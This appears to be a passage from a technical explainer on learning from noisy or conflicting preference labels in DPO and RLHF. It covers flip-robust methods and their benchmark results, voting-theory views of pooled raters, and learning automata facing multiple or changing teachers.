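In the example, this gives A a weight of 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.64. The learned preference is now weaker than if developers had done nothing, because smoothing acts like a second round of flips. Smoothing is meant to limit the model's confidence in individual labels. Most datasets have only one label per pair, and plain DPO pushes the model towards certainty on each, whereas smoothing stops at 80%. Robust DPO's push never fades, even when the model already agrees with a label, so a model that can memorise individual labels will keep strengthening the flipped ones too.

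### Estimating the noise

If developers don't know ε, they can try to estimate it together with the preferences. This is possible in principle because flips cap the observed preference rate at 1 − ε, while the Bradley–Terry model has no such cap. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates ε on comparisons held out of training, because the training comparisons give too low an estimate. The method must assume that ε is below one half because, as with the unreliable sensors, a mostly reliable rater and a mostly unreliable one with opposite preferences produce identical data.

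Other methods do not use a single flip rate for all labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give each pair of responses its own flip probability, which they predict from how long the responses are, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model scores them. They then fit the flip formula directly to the observed labels.

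This changes which labels have the most influence. Suppose the model gives a label a 5% chance of being right, and ε is 0.2. Plain DPO pushes towards that label with a strength of 0.95, smoothing with 0.75, and robust DPO with 1.28. Xu and colleagues' method pushes with a strength of 0.12, because such a surprising label is probably a flip. If the estimated flip probability exceeds one half, the push changes direction.

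Two newer methods compare each label with the model's own prediction. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts with ordinary DPO, then treats each label as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied, depending on how strongly the prediction supports it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) keeps every label that matches the prediction at full weight, reduces the weight of labels that clearly contradict it, and can reverse a label.

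Using the model to check the raters' labels is risky. If the trained model and its starting version share an error, a correct label will look like a flip, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. Even a model that matched the true preferences exactly couldn't find every flip. Luo and colleagues calculate that if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test on that one label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|s|), where s is the true score difference. For the 90% pair this is 10%, because a careful rater would choose the less popular response that often.

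Imperfect corrections can still help. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model disagreed with, which were 25% of HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference labels from Anthropic, and 20% of a set of summaries. DPO training then produced larger gains than it did with the original labels.

### Training on flipped labels

Luo and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They trained it on 19,852 comparisons, flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, and gave robust DPO and smoothing the true flip rate. A separate reward model then compared the responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means doing as well as that model:

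| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | Smoothing | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 43.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 36.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 29.9% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Plain DPO's performance fell with the first 10% of flips, and there was no sign of a level below which flips did no harm. Smoothing did worse than no correction, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the second round of flips. Robust DPO recovered only part of the lost performance, even with the correct ε.

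Robust DPO did much better in Chowdhury and colleagues' own 2024 test, in which a GPT-2 model learned to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. Plain DPO's average reward fell from 0.99 to 0.88, while robust DPO's stayed at 0.99. But the test included only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, which made the task easier than judging chatbot responses.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO held steady at every flip rate, but apparently not because they found the flips. Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. RW-DPO's did so about twice as often as chance, but between half and three-quarters of its correction still went to unflipped labels. Cho and colleagues got a better result in their own test with 20% flips, where a flipped pair got a higher "flipped" score than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. Both methods also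 beat plain DPO on the original labels. Perhaps they help by training less strongly on any pair that is hard for the model to fit, whether or not its label is wrong.

Reward models can look much less sensitive to flipped labels than the language models in that table. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two reward models on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. With 10% flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% flipped it was still above 61%. But the average score difference between preferred and rejected responses had halved by the time 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

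The flip formula explains why the two measures diverge. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips preserve that order. The score difference also depends on the strength of the preference, which flips reduce. But the formula doesn't fit the results perfectly. Even for close pairs, the score difference should shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the average difference should have halved by the time 25% of the labels are swapped, if not earlier. The larger model's scores must have departed from the exact fit that the formula assumes.

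Wu also used reward models trained on swapped labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the picks scored no better than random ones. The corrupted reward model's own scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

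*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a larger loss of accuracy. Replacing half the labels with random ones, which reverses about a quarter of all the labels, lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 75.7%. Making every label random, which reverses about half of them, lowered it to 53.2%, close to chance. In these experiments, learning stopped when about half the labels were reversed, but reversing fewer also reduced accuracy.

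### Errors that favour one side

So far we have assumed that an error is equally likely in either direction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different flip rate for each direction, so the guarantee about order no longer holds.

Suppose that length impresses raters. Those who would prefer the shorter response on reflection choose the longer one by mistake 30% of the time, while the opposite mistake happens only 5% of the time. If the longer response deserves to win 40% of comparisons, its observed rate is

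0.95 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.56

The worse response now wins, although the raters are wrong on only 20% of labels for this pair, the same error rate as in the first example. Uniform flips at that rate would have given it 44% and kept the order correct. These two rates reverse the order of every pair in which the longer response deserves to win between 31% and 50% of the time. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 increases the error by raising the 56% to 60%.

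Luo and colleagues simulated errors of this kind by making label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. They used a simple linear model, in which preferences have a direction and the error is the angle between the learned direction and the true one. Plain DPO was off by about 22 degrees on average when the flips were random and 34 degrees when they depended on the feature. Robust DPO brought the strength of the learned preferences closer to the truth but left the direction 34 degrees off, and RW-DPO reduced the angle only to 32 degrees.

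There is good evidence that real raters' errors are systematically biased. Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write more and less assertive responses, and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people noticed. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive, as one would expect if raters favour that tone.

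Difficulty also affects how consistent labels are. Boerstler and colleagues' participants changed their answers more often on pairs they found hard, and the experts who labelled the 5,651 pairs agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. Errors on hard pairs can do more damage than errors on easy ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest differences. Swapping half of all labels at random changed only slightly more, 44%.

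Even random swaps can bias a model. As Wu raised the swap rate from 0% to 30%, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The swaps were unrelated to length, but they probably weakened subtler signals of quality more than they weakened the simple signal of length.

An obvious response is to drop the least consistent raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tried this on ratings of how harmful prompts were. The majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any raters would flip some close votes by chance, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was systematic. They connect it with long-standing survey research in which people without a real opinion answer anyway, guided by the wording or order of the options.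 *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a rater's state and what they have recently seen could also shift labels systematically. Preference datasets rarely record either, so developers can't easily correct for them.

Repeating pairs shows where raters are inconsistent, but not which mistakes they make every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so would look perfectly reliable. Asking raters to explain their labels may not catch errors either. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They didn't object in 91% of 200 such trials, and some went on to explain why the rejected response was better.

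## Several teachers who disagree

Two raters who make no mistakes can still label the same pair differently because they want different things from a response. Correcting for random flips doesn't help, since neither label is a mistake. Automata researchers began studying this problem in the 1970s, with a learner that gives one answer and receives replies from several teachers at once.

Narendra and Koditschek (1977), in *Fixed Structure Automata in a Multi-Teacher Environment*, introduced the multi-teacher setting for automata with a fixed set of internal states and asked what happens when a new teacher joins an existing group. Thathachar and Bhakthavathsalam (1978) studied learners that update their probabilities, but only with two teachers. Baba (1983), in *The absolutely expedient nonlinear reinforcement schemes under the unknown multiteacher environment*, allowed any number of teachers.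 Baba's *Learning Behaviors of Stochastic Automata and Some Applications* (1983) extended the theory to graded replies and to teachers who change over time. One suggested use is a fishing fleet, where the learner picks a sea area and each ship acts as a teacher by reporting a good or poor catch.

### Baba's rule

Each teacher's reply is a number between 0 (full approval) and 1 (full disapproval). Let s̄ be the average of the replies to answer i. The learner then updates the probability of every other answer j to

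pⱼ × [1 − λ(1 − s̄) + μs̄]

and answer i takes up the difference. Here λ and μ are the reward step and the penalty step from the theorem on absolutely expedient rules. If all the teachers approve, the learner takes the full reward step, and if they all disapprove, it takes the full penalty step. Otherwise it mixes the two in proportion. With λ = 0.09 and μ = 0.03, approval from two teachers out of three cuts the probability of every other answer by 5%.

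Let Cᵢ be the expected average penalty for answer i, and C̄ the learner's current average over all its answers. Then

expected change in pᵢ = (λ + μ) pᵢ(C̄ − Cᵢ)

This is the replicator equation again, and it depends on the teachers only through their average. A learner that consulted one teacher at random at each step would have the same expected change but more random variation around it.

Baba's theorem mainly requires that one answer always have a lower expected penalty, averaged over the teachers, than every other answer. The gap must be at least a fixed margin at every step, regardless of what happened before. The learner is then ε-optimal. The teachers can grow stricter or more lenient as long as the same answer keeps its lead. They can also copy one another, because the condition concerns only their average expected penalty.

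The proof tracks p, the probability of the leading answer. By the replicator equation, p rises in expectation at every step. Since p can't exceed 1, the martingale convergence theorem implies that it converges with probability 1. The limit must be 0 or 1, because at any value in between the expected rise would stay above zero.

That leaves the chance that p settles at 0. Baba bounds it with an exponential function, much as Norman did for a single teacher:

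h = (e^(x(1−p)/a) − 1) / (e^(x/a) − 1)

where a is the step size that scales both λ and μ, and x is a positive constant. The function is 0 when the learner is certain of the leading answer and 1 when it has abandoned it. For a suitable x, h never rises on average, so its starting value is an upper limit on the chance of wrong lock-in. For small steps the starting value is roughly e^(−xp/a), with p at its initial value. Halving the step size squares this small number.

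Averaging helps when the teachers share a favourite. For the reward–inaction rule at a = 0.1, averaging ten independent teachers, each wrong 45% of the time, reduces the risk of locking onto the wrong action from 12% to about 3%, by the same diffusion approximation as before.

### The average and the majority

The theorem doesn't require the teachers to share a favourite. Suppose three teachers have these penalty probabilities:

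| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Teacher 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Answer B has the lowest average, so a learner that takes small steps almost certainly settles on B, although two of the three teachers rank it second.

Besides averaging the replies, Ünsal's *Stochastic Learning Automata* mentions weighted averages and an AND-gate, which counts a reply as approval only if every teacher approves. With independent replies, the AND-gate also favours B, which wins unanimous approval 32% of the time, compared with 8% for A. But a majority vote favours A, which wins approval 83% of the time, compared with 79% for B. Each method turns the three teachers into one composite teacher, and a reward–inaction learner is ε-optimal with all of these composites, so we can't use the convergence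 proof to choose between the methods.

The learner's choice also depends on who is in the group. If a fourth teacher with the same views as the first joins, the averages become 0.30 for A and 0.325 for B, and the learner switches to A. A teacher whose penalty probabilities vary widely from answer to answer has a lot of influence on that choice. Being strict about everything gives a teacher no extra influence, because it raises every answer's penalty equally.

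Whether B is the right answer for the fishing fleet depends on whether the crews share the catch. If they do, and each report measures the size of the catch, B is best for everyone because it has the highest total. If each crew keeps its own fish, two crews would do better in A and the third would do very badly there. The penalty probabilities are the same in both cases.

### Pooled preference labels

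Developers who collect preference labels from many people usually fit one reward model to all of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fit to such labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average rate of winning against the others.

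The proof is short. When the fit is as good as possible, each response's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its observed win rates:

Σ σ(s(A) − s(other)) = Σ P(A preferred to other)

The left-hand side grows with s(A), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited labels, an even mix of pairs, and a model that can set each response's score freely.

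Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which people value three responses differently:

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A in 40% and C in 90%, so its average is 65%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although A has the highest average value and a majority prefers it to each alternative. The fitted scores predict that B beats A about 54% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. Training enlarges this small error. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the exact solution for RLHF gives B about 81% of the probability and A about 19%.

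If C had not been among the responses, A would have won, even though nobody's opinion of A or B would be any different. This happens because a reward model's score for a response depends on the other responses it was compared with. Baba's learner doesn't have this problem, because its teachers approve or disapprove of each answer on its own.

This matters in practice for language models, because the model that generates the competing responses may phrase the same answer in many ways. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to preference training, describes a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Adding a near-duplicate is then guaranteed to hardly change any score, provided that similar responses have similar win rates. Developers still have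 to decide how to measure similarity.

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. This can also change the winner, because it replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests and comes first.

The choice of raters has the same effect as adding the fourth teacher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise society's preferences. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Ali and colleagues found that the demographic mix of raters and the way their disagreements are handled can both change the trained model's behaviour.

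### When pooling is reasonable

Choosing B in the last example is defensible because B is worth something to everyone, while A is worth nothing to 40% of people. The Borda count tends to favour compromises of this kind over responses that some people love and others hate. Critics reply that it also favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

Pooling also limits the influence of a small group with very intense preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. They show that the Borda count replaces the value each person puts on a response with its rank among the alternatives. If the 60% group valued A at 1,000 instead of 10, the labels would be the same.

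Pooling sometimes ranks responses in the same order as their average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases where people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild further condition. Differences in taste that are unrelated to the content of the responses might come close to meeting these requirements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related result by Shirali and colleagues, who give conditions under which the best single model for everyone is the one that maximises average reward across types of user. Finding that model may require knowing which type of user gave each label, and developers often don't know this.

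The assumption fails when a response matters far more to one group than to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants makes the response 1 point less valuable to 80% of users and 20 points more valuable to the other 20%. The mention raises the average value by 3.2 points, but users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

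More labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations, each choosing between a response worth 0 to everyone and a second response. The second response is worth 3 to half of the first population and −1 to the rest, so it is better on average. It is worth 1 to half of the second population and −3 to the rest, so there it is worse on average. Both populations split 50–50 between the responses, so no method that uses only their comparisons can tell the populations apart.

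Developers can avoid the problem in the college example by giving the reward model the missing context. If students mention their family income in the prompt, the model can learn to score the grant information highly for those who need it.

Real reward models score all responses with one shared set of parameters, so they can't set each score freely. This can cause a more basic failure. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a linear reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order from the one every rater agrees on. This can happen when fitting the other comparisons reduces the total loss more than fitting the unanimous one. The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common.

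### Majorities that form a cycle

Sometimes every person has a consistent ranking but the group doesn't. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible.

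A reward model fitted to these labels still produces scores. B ranks first by Borda count, with an average win rate of 55%, compared with 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. A developer who looked only at the scores would see an ordinary ranking and wouldn't know that 65% of people prefer A to B.

One alternative is to aim for a mixture of responses. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other response or mixture can beat in a majority comparison. In this example it gives A 50% of the time, C 30%, and B, the Borda winner, 20%. If the model answers this way, any other response or mixture wins exactly half of the comparisons against it.

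Nash learning from human feedback trains language models towards this target by treating training as a game between two models, each trying to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. Halpern and colleagues report a guarantee for it by Gölz and colleagues, who assume that people value responses between 0 and 1 and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. The guarantee limits how many times higher the average value could have been with the best possible model. For large η, this factor is about η/2 in the worst case for Nash learning, and no method can improve on that if each rater supplies one anonymous comparison. For ordinary reward learning without the penalty for departing from the starting model, the worst case is at least about η.

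More reliable raters make the worst case worse because a rater who almost always picks the better response does so whether it is slightly better or much better. The labels therefore contain less information about how much people care.

Nash learning doesn't protect minorities either. If one response beats every other by majority vote, even if each majority is just 51%, the maximal lottery gives that response every time. In the college example it would leave out the grants, as the Borda count does.

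### Reward models that represent disagreement

Developers can record the disagreement instead of choosing a better way to average. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores, as a mean and a variance or as probabilities for ten score levels. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects how people judge the response.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The type of prompt originally gave away which standard applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then used 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one:

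| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten score levels, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a response's range, so it penalises responses that do badly by either standard. Using it nearly halved failures compared with the standard model but lowered accuracy by 2 points. Without the cautious score, the new model did worse than the standard one, so the benefit came from using the ranges cautiously.

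The mixture of standards also showed up in the models' scores. In the version with a mean and a variance, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all labels concerned helpfulness and 77% when all concerned harmlessness, but only 53% when the data combined both. Differences in values among real people may be harder to detect, since this experiment mixed two known standards and a language model supplied the labels. Using the cautious score is also a choice about values, because it gives a strong objection more weight than strong support.

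Other methods fit several reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe using a small collection of models that together reproduce the observed share of people who prefer each response. Such a collection can represent a cycle. In the earlier example, three reward models, one for each ranking, with weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, match all three majorities exactly. The developer could then show users several responses, pick the reward model that best fits each user, or choose one at random each time. Fitting a model to each person usually takes more labels than one person provides, and could reinforce people's existing views.

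A third approach keeps the single score but makes the voting rule explicit. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design training losses that correspond to different voting rules and prove which fairness conditions each one satisfies or violates. Developers can then choose the rule deliberately instead of getting the Borda count by default. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that some links between voting theory and preference training are still at the preprint stage and not settled practice.

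Some aims, such as fairness, need better data whatever the method. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness would choose the first. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater isn't enough to make this choice, because a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same 50–50 split as one that is strongly divided. Two comparisons per rater can be enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences relate to the features of responses, because each person's first answer helps predict their second if the population is divided but not if it is indifferent. To use this, developers have to record which labels came from the same person.

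## A teacher whose judgements change

A teacher can grow stricter without changing favourites. For example, it might approve of answer A 90% of the time and answer B 80%, and later approve of A only 15% of the time and B 5%. A is still the best answer, so what the learner has learned still holds. If the teacher instead comes to prefer B, the learner has to undo what it has learned. Reward–inaction still works when the teacher grows stricter, but it may never recover when the teacher's favourite changes.

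### The same favourite throughout

Baba and Sawaragi proved in 1975 that reward–inaction can remain ε-optimal with a changing teacher. Baba reports that their proof required one answer's penalty probability to be lower than every other answer's by at least a fixed margin at every step, regardless of what happened before. Baba's later theorem for several teachers applies the same condition to the average across teachers.

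As in that theorem, the best answer's probability rises on average at every step, at least as fast as it would under a stationary teacher with that margin.

Leniency still affects the risk of wrong lock-in. With a step size of 0.05 and an even start, the diffusion formula gives a risk of about 9% for a teacher whose approval rates are fixed at 90% for A and 80% for B, and a negligible risk for one whose rates are fixed at 15% and 5%. The rates differ by 10 points in both cases, but the risk depends on their ratio.

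The margin also has to stay fixed. Suppose a margin of 10 points halves every 1,000 steps. With a step size of a = 0.05, the average path climbs from 50% to 99.9% before the margin fades. With a = 0.005, it reaches only about 67%. Smaller steps normally make a reward–inaction learner more reliable, but here they make it too slow to learn the preference before the margin fades.

### After the favourite changes

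For example, a teacher might approve of the right answer 55% of the time and the wrong one 45% of the time, until the right and wrong answers switch. The learner uses reward–inaction with a = 0.05.

The probability that the learner gives the answer that is now right is p, and its expected change per step is a(d₁ − d₂)p(1 − p). A small change in p changes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. On the average path, the log-odds therefore rise by a(d₁ − d₂) = 0.005 per step, wherever the learner starts. Before the swap they fell at the same rate, so the learner needs as many steps to return to an earlier value of p as it took to move away from it.

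The average path ignores luck, which matters a great deal here. The last column of this table gives the chance that a run gets back to even at all, by the same diffusion approximation as before:

| Probability of the old favourite at the swap | Steps back to even on the average path | Chance of getting back to even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 440 | 56% |
| 99% | about 920 | 8% |
| 99.9999% | about 2,800 | 8 in a million |

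A learner that gives the old favourite 99% of the time gives the newly right answer only about once in 100 steps. The teacher still approves of the old favourite 45% of the time, and each approval makes the newly right answer rarer. Most runs therefore never recover, and any recovery in the average path comes from the few that do.

The reward–penalty rule behaves quite differently. After the swap, the expected change in p is

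0.05 × (0.55 − p)

so on average each step closes 5% of the gap between p and 55%. From its usual resting place, where the newly right answer has a probability of 45%, the learner is back to even after about 14 steps. Even if it somehow started with the old favourite at 99.9999%, it would need only about 47. But it then rests at 55% again. It recovers quickly because it never learned very much.

Training with GRPO is closer to reward–inaction in this respect. According to Rad and colleagues' equation, a model that is 99.9% certain of an answer takes roughly ten times as long to return to 50% as one that is 99% certain, and each further nine multiplies the time by roughly ten again. A model that gives one answer 99% of the time will also write eight identical answers in 92% of its groups of eight, and these groups contain no comparison with the alternative. If a developer repairs a faulty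 checker halfway through training, the model may be slow to unlearn what the old checker rewarded.

### A teacher who switches at random

Tsetlin studied a teacher who switches at random between several fixed behaviours. *Switching Models for Non-Stationary Random Environments*, by Oommen and Masum, describes the model with H behaviours, each with its own penalty probabilities. At every step, the teacher moves to each of the other behaviours with probability δ, and otherwise stays in the current one. With two behaviours, the teacher keeps each one for 1/δ steps on average. In the long run, the teacher spends the same share of time in every behaviour, however often it switches.

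Oommen and Masum also describe teachers whose moods change less regularly. A teacher might leave a lenient mood with probability 0.001 per step and a strict mood with probability 0.004, and so would be lenient 80% of the time. In another version, the chance of switching shrinks geometrically, so the teacher eventually stops switching. They calculate how often each behaviour occurs but leave open how well learners would perform.

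Very fast switching hardly affects the learner. If a teacher tosses a coin before every reply to choose between two sets of penalty probabilities, the teacher is equivalent to a stationary one with the averaged probabilities. Narendra and Thathachar therefore expected ε-optimal rules to work well if the switching averages out long before the learner converges. The learner then settles on the answer that is best on average, although that answer may be wrong under some of the sets.

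Slower switching favours learners with a limited memory. Tsetlin's own automaton moves among internal states instead of updating probabilities. It has N states for each answer, arranged by depth. Approval moves it one state deeper. Disapproval moves it one state shallower or, if it is already in the shallowest state, makes it change to another answer. N therefore limits how much past approval it can store.

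For the teacher with approval rates of 55% and 45%, we can calculate how often the automaton gives the right answer:

| Depth N | Teacher never swaps | Teacher swaps every 1,000 steps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 72% |
| 16 | 96% | 87% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 67% |

More depth is always better when the teacher never swaps, but with a swapping teacher the best depth is about 16. A shallow automaton gives up the right answer after a few unlucky replies, while a deep one is slow to abandon an answer that has stopped being right. Starting from its deepest state, an automaton of depth 16 takes about 117 replies on average to change its answer. One of depth 100 takes about 955, by which time the teacher may have swapped back. If the teacher swaps only every 10,000 steps, the best depth rises to about 26, and the automaton is right 97% of the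 time.

These good results depend on one answer having a penalty probability above one half and the other below. Mackie (1980), in *Theory and application of learning automata*, built a Tsetlin automaton from digital electronics, with 2,048 states per answer, and tested it on teachers that swapped the two answers' penalty probabilities at regular intervals. When the probabilities were 15/16 and 1/16, the automaton followed every swap. When they were 3/16 and 1/16, it kept giving the same answer despite the swaps, because both answers were approved more often than not, which moved it deeper into the states for the answer it was already giving. When they were 15/16 and 3/4, both answers were mostly penalised, and it kept changing between them.

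Krylov modified the automaton so that greater depth would bring it closer to optimal with any stationary teacher. His version treats half of all disapprovals, chosen at random, as approvals. As Mackie points out, this has the same effect as halving every penalty probability, so none is ever above one half. The machine then tends to go deeper whichever answer it is giving, which makes it hard for a deep one to follow a teacher that switches. In one of Mackie's tests, a deep Krylov automaton failed to follow the swaps even though the penalty probabilities were 0 and 15/16, almost as far apart as possible.

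Choosing the depth requires some idea of how often the teacher switches. In *VDHLA*, Nikhalat-Jahromi, Saghiri and Meybodi (2023) use a second learner to set the depth. Whenever the automaton is about to abandon an answer, the second learner increases the depth, reduces it or leaves it unchanged, depending on how well the automaton has been doing. In their simulations, this method did better than the standard automata with both stationary and changing teachers.

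### Better than guessing at any speed

Varsavskij and Vorontsova applied a learner with changing probabilities to Tsetlin's switching teacher. According to Narendra and Thathachar, they showed that this learner can be expedient at every possible switching rate.

A short calculation shows how the reward–penalty rule can achieve this. Let e be the learner's average lead over guessing, meaning the probability of the currently right answer minus one half. With approval rates of 55% and 45% and a = 0.05, one reply changes e to 0.95e + 0.0025 on average. The teacher then swaps with probability δ, which turns a lead into an equal deficit, so the expected lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2δ. In the long run these effects balance at

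e = 0.0025(1 − 2δ) / (1 − 0.95(1 − 2δ))

This is positive for every δ below one half, which is the upper limit for two behaviours in Oommen and Masum's account. The learner gives the right answer 54.8% of the time if the teacher swaps on average every 1,000 steps, 53.6% if every 100, and 50.8% if every ten.

A reward–inaction learner with the same teacher eventually does no better than guessing, because it settles permanently on one answer, and the swapping teacher makes that answer right half the time. It is therefore not even expedient with this teacher, although it is ε-optimal with every stationary one.

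Other teachers change gradually instead of in jumps. Chandrasekaran and Shen studied this case in 1967. In Narendra and Thathachar's summary of the result, reward–penalty seems to work satisfactorily if the teacher changes slowly enough, but ε-optimal rules tend to settle on one answer and lose the ability to change. At a = 0.05, the reward–penalty learner lags about 20 steps behind the teacher, which hardly matters if opinions take thousands of steps to shift. Slow change is dangerous for reward–inaction because the learner has time to become nearly certain of one answer before the teacher's favourite changes.

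### Teachers who repeat a cycle

A teacher's judgements might follow a regular pattern, such as being stricter at weekends. If the learner knows the length of the cycle, it can treat the changing teacher as several stationary ones. It keeps a separate automaton for each day of the week and uses each one only on its own day. The Saturday automaton faces only the Saturday teacher, so the usual guarantees apply to it.

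Using a separate automaton for each day of the week slows learning, because each one receives only a seventh of the replies. With one question a day and the 45% teacher, reward–inaction at a = 0.05 would need about 3,000 days instead of 440.

If the learner knows only an upper limit on the length of the cycle, it can use the two-level system that Narendra and Viswanathan proposed in 1972. The upper automaton guesses a length, such as five steps. Five lower automata then answer one question each, and the upper automaton uses the average of the teacher's responses as feedback on its guess. If the true length is seven, each of the five lower automata meets a different phase of the cycle each time it answers, so it can't learn a useful answer. With a guess of seven, each meets the same phase every time and can improve, so that guess gradually receives more approval. In simulations with ε-optimal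 rules, the upper automaton converged to the true length. A guess of 14 would also separate the phases correctly, but each lower automaton would learn half as fast.

### Resetting, limits and forgetting

Most changes in a teacher's judgements don't follow a schedule. Narendra and Thathachar suggested two ways to keep an ε-optimal learner responsive to such changes, but nobody had yet compared them with the plain reward–penalty rule.

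One remedy is for the learner to reset all the answers to equal probability at regular intervals. Suppose the teacher swaps every 1,000 steps and the learner resets at the same moments. With a = 0.05, reward–inaction gives the right answer about 86% of the time on the average path. If it resets every 500 steps, this falls to about 75%, because it spends more time relearning. If it never resets, it ends up right 50% of the time. Resetting works best when the developer knows when the teacher will change, for instance because they are about to give raters new instructions.

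The other remedy keeps every probability away from 0 and 1. If no answer can go above 95%, a learner with two answers still gives the less favoured one at least once in 20 steps on average, so it can't get stuck permanently. After a swap, the average path returns to equal probabilities in about 590 steps. But the learner gives the worse answer 5% of the time even when nothing is changing. The penalty for departing from the starting model in RLHF has a similar effect. With approval rates of 55% and 45%, β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the exact solution gives the better answer only 73% of the time, so the other answer still appears often enough for training to respond if it improves.

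Learners that keep a record of approval rates, as pursuit automata do, need a different way to forget. If an answer had a 55% approval rate over 1,000 replies and its true rate then drops to 45%, the plain average takes another 1,000 replies to fall to 50%. A discounted average gives each new reply a fixed weight, say 5%, and shrinks the weight of all older replies. This average reaches 50% after about 14 replies.

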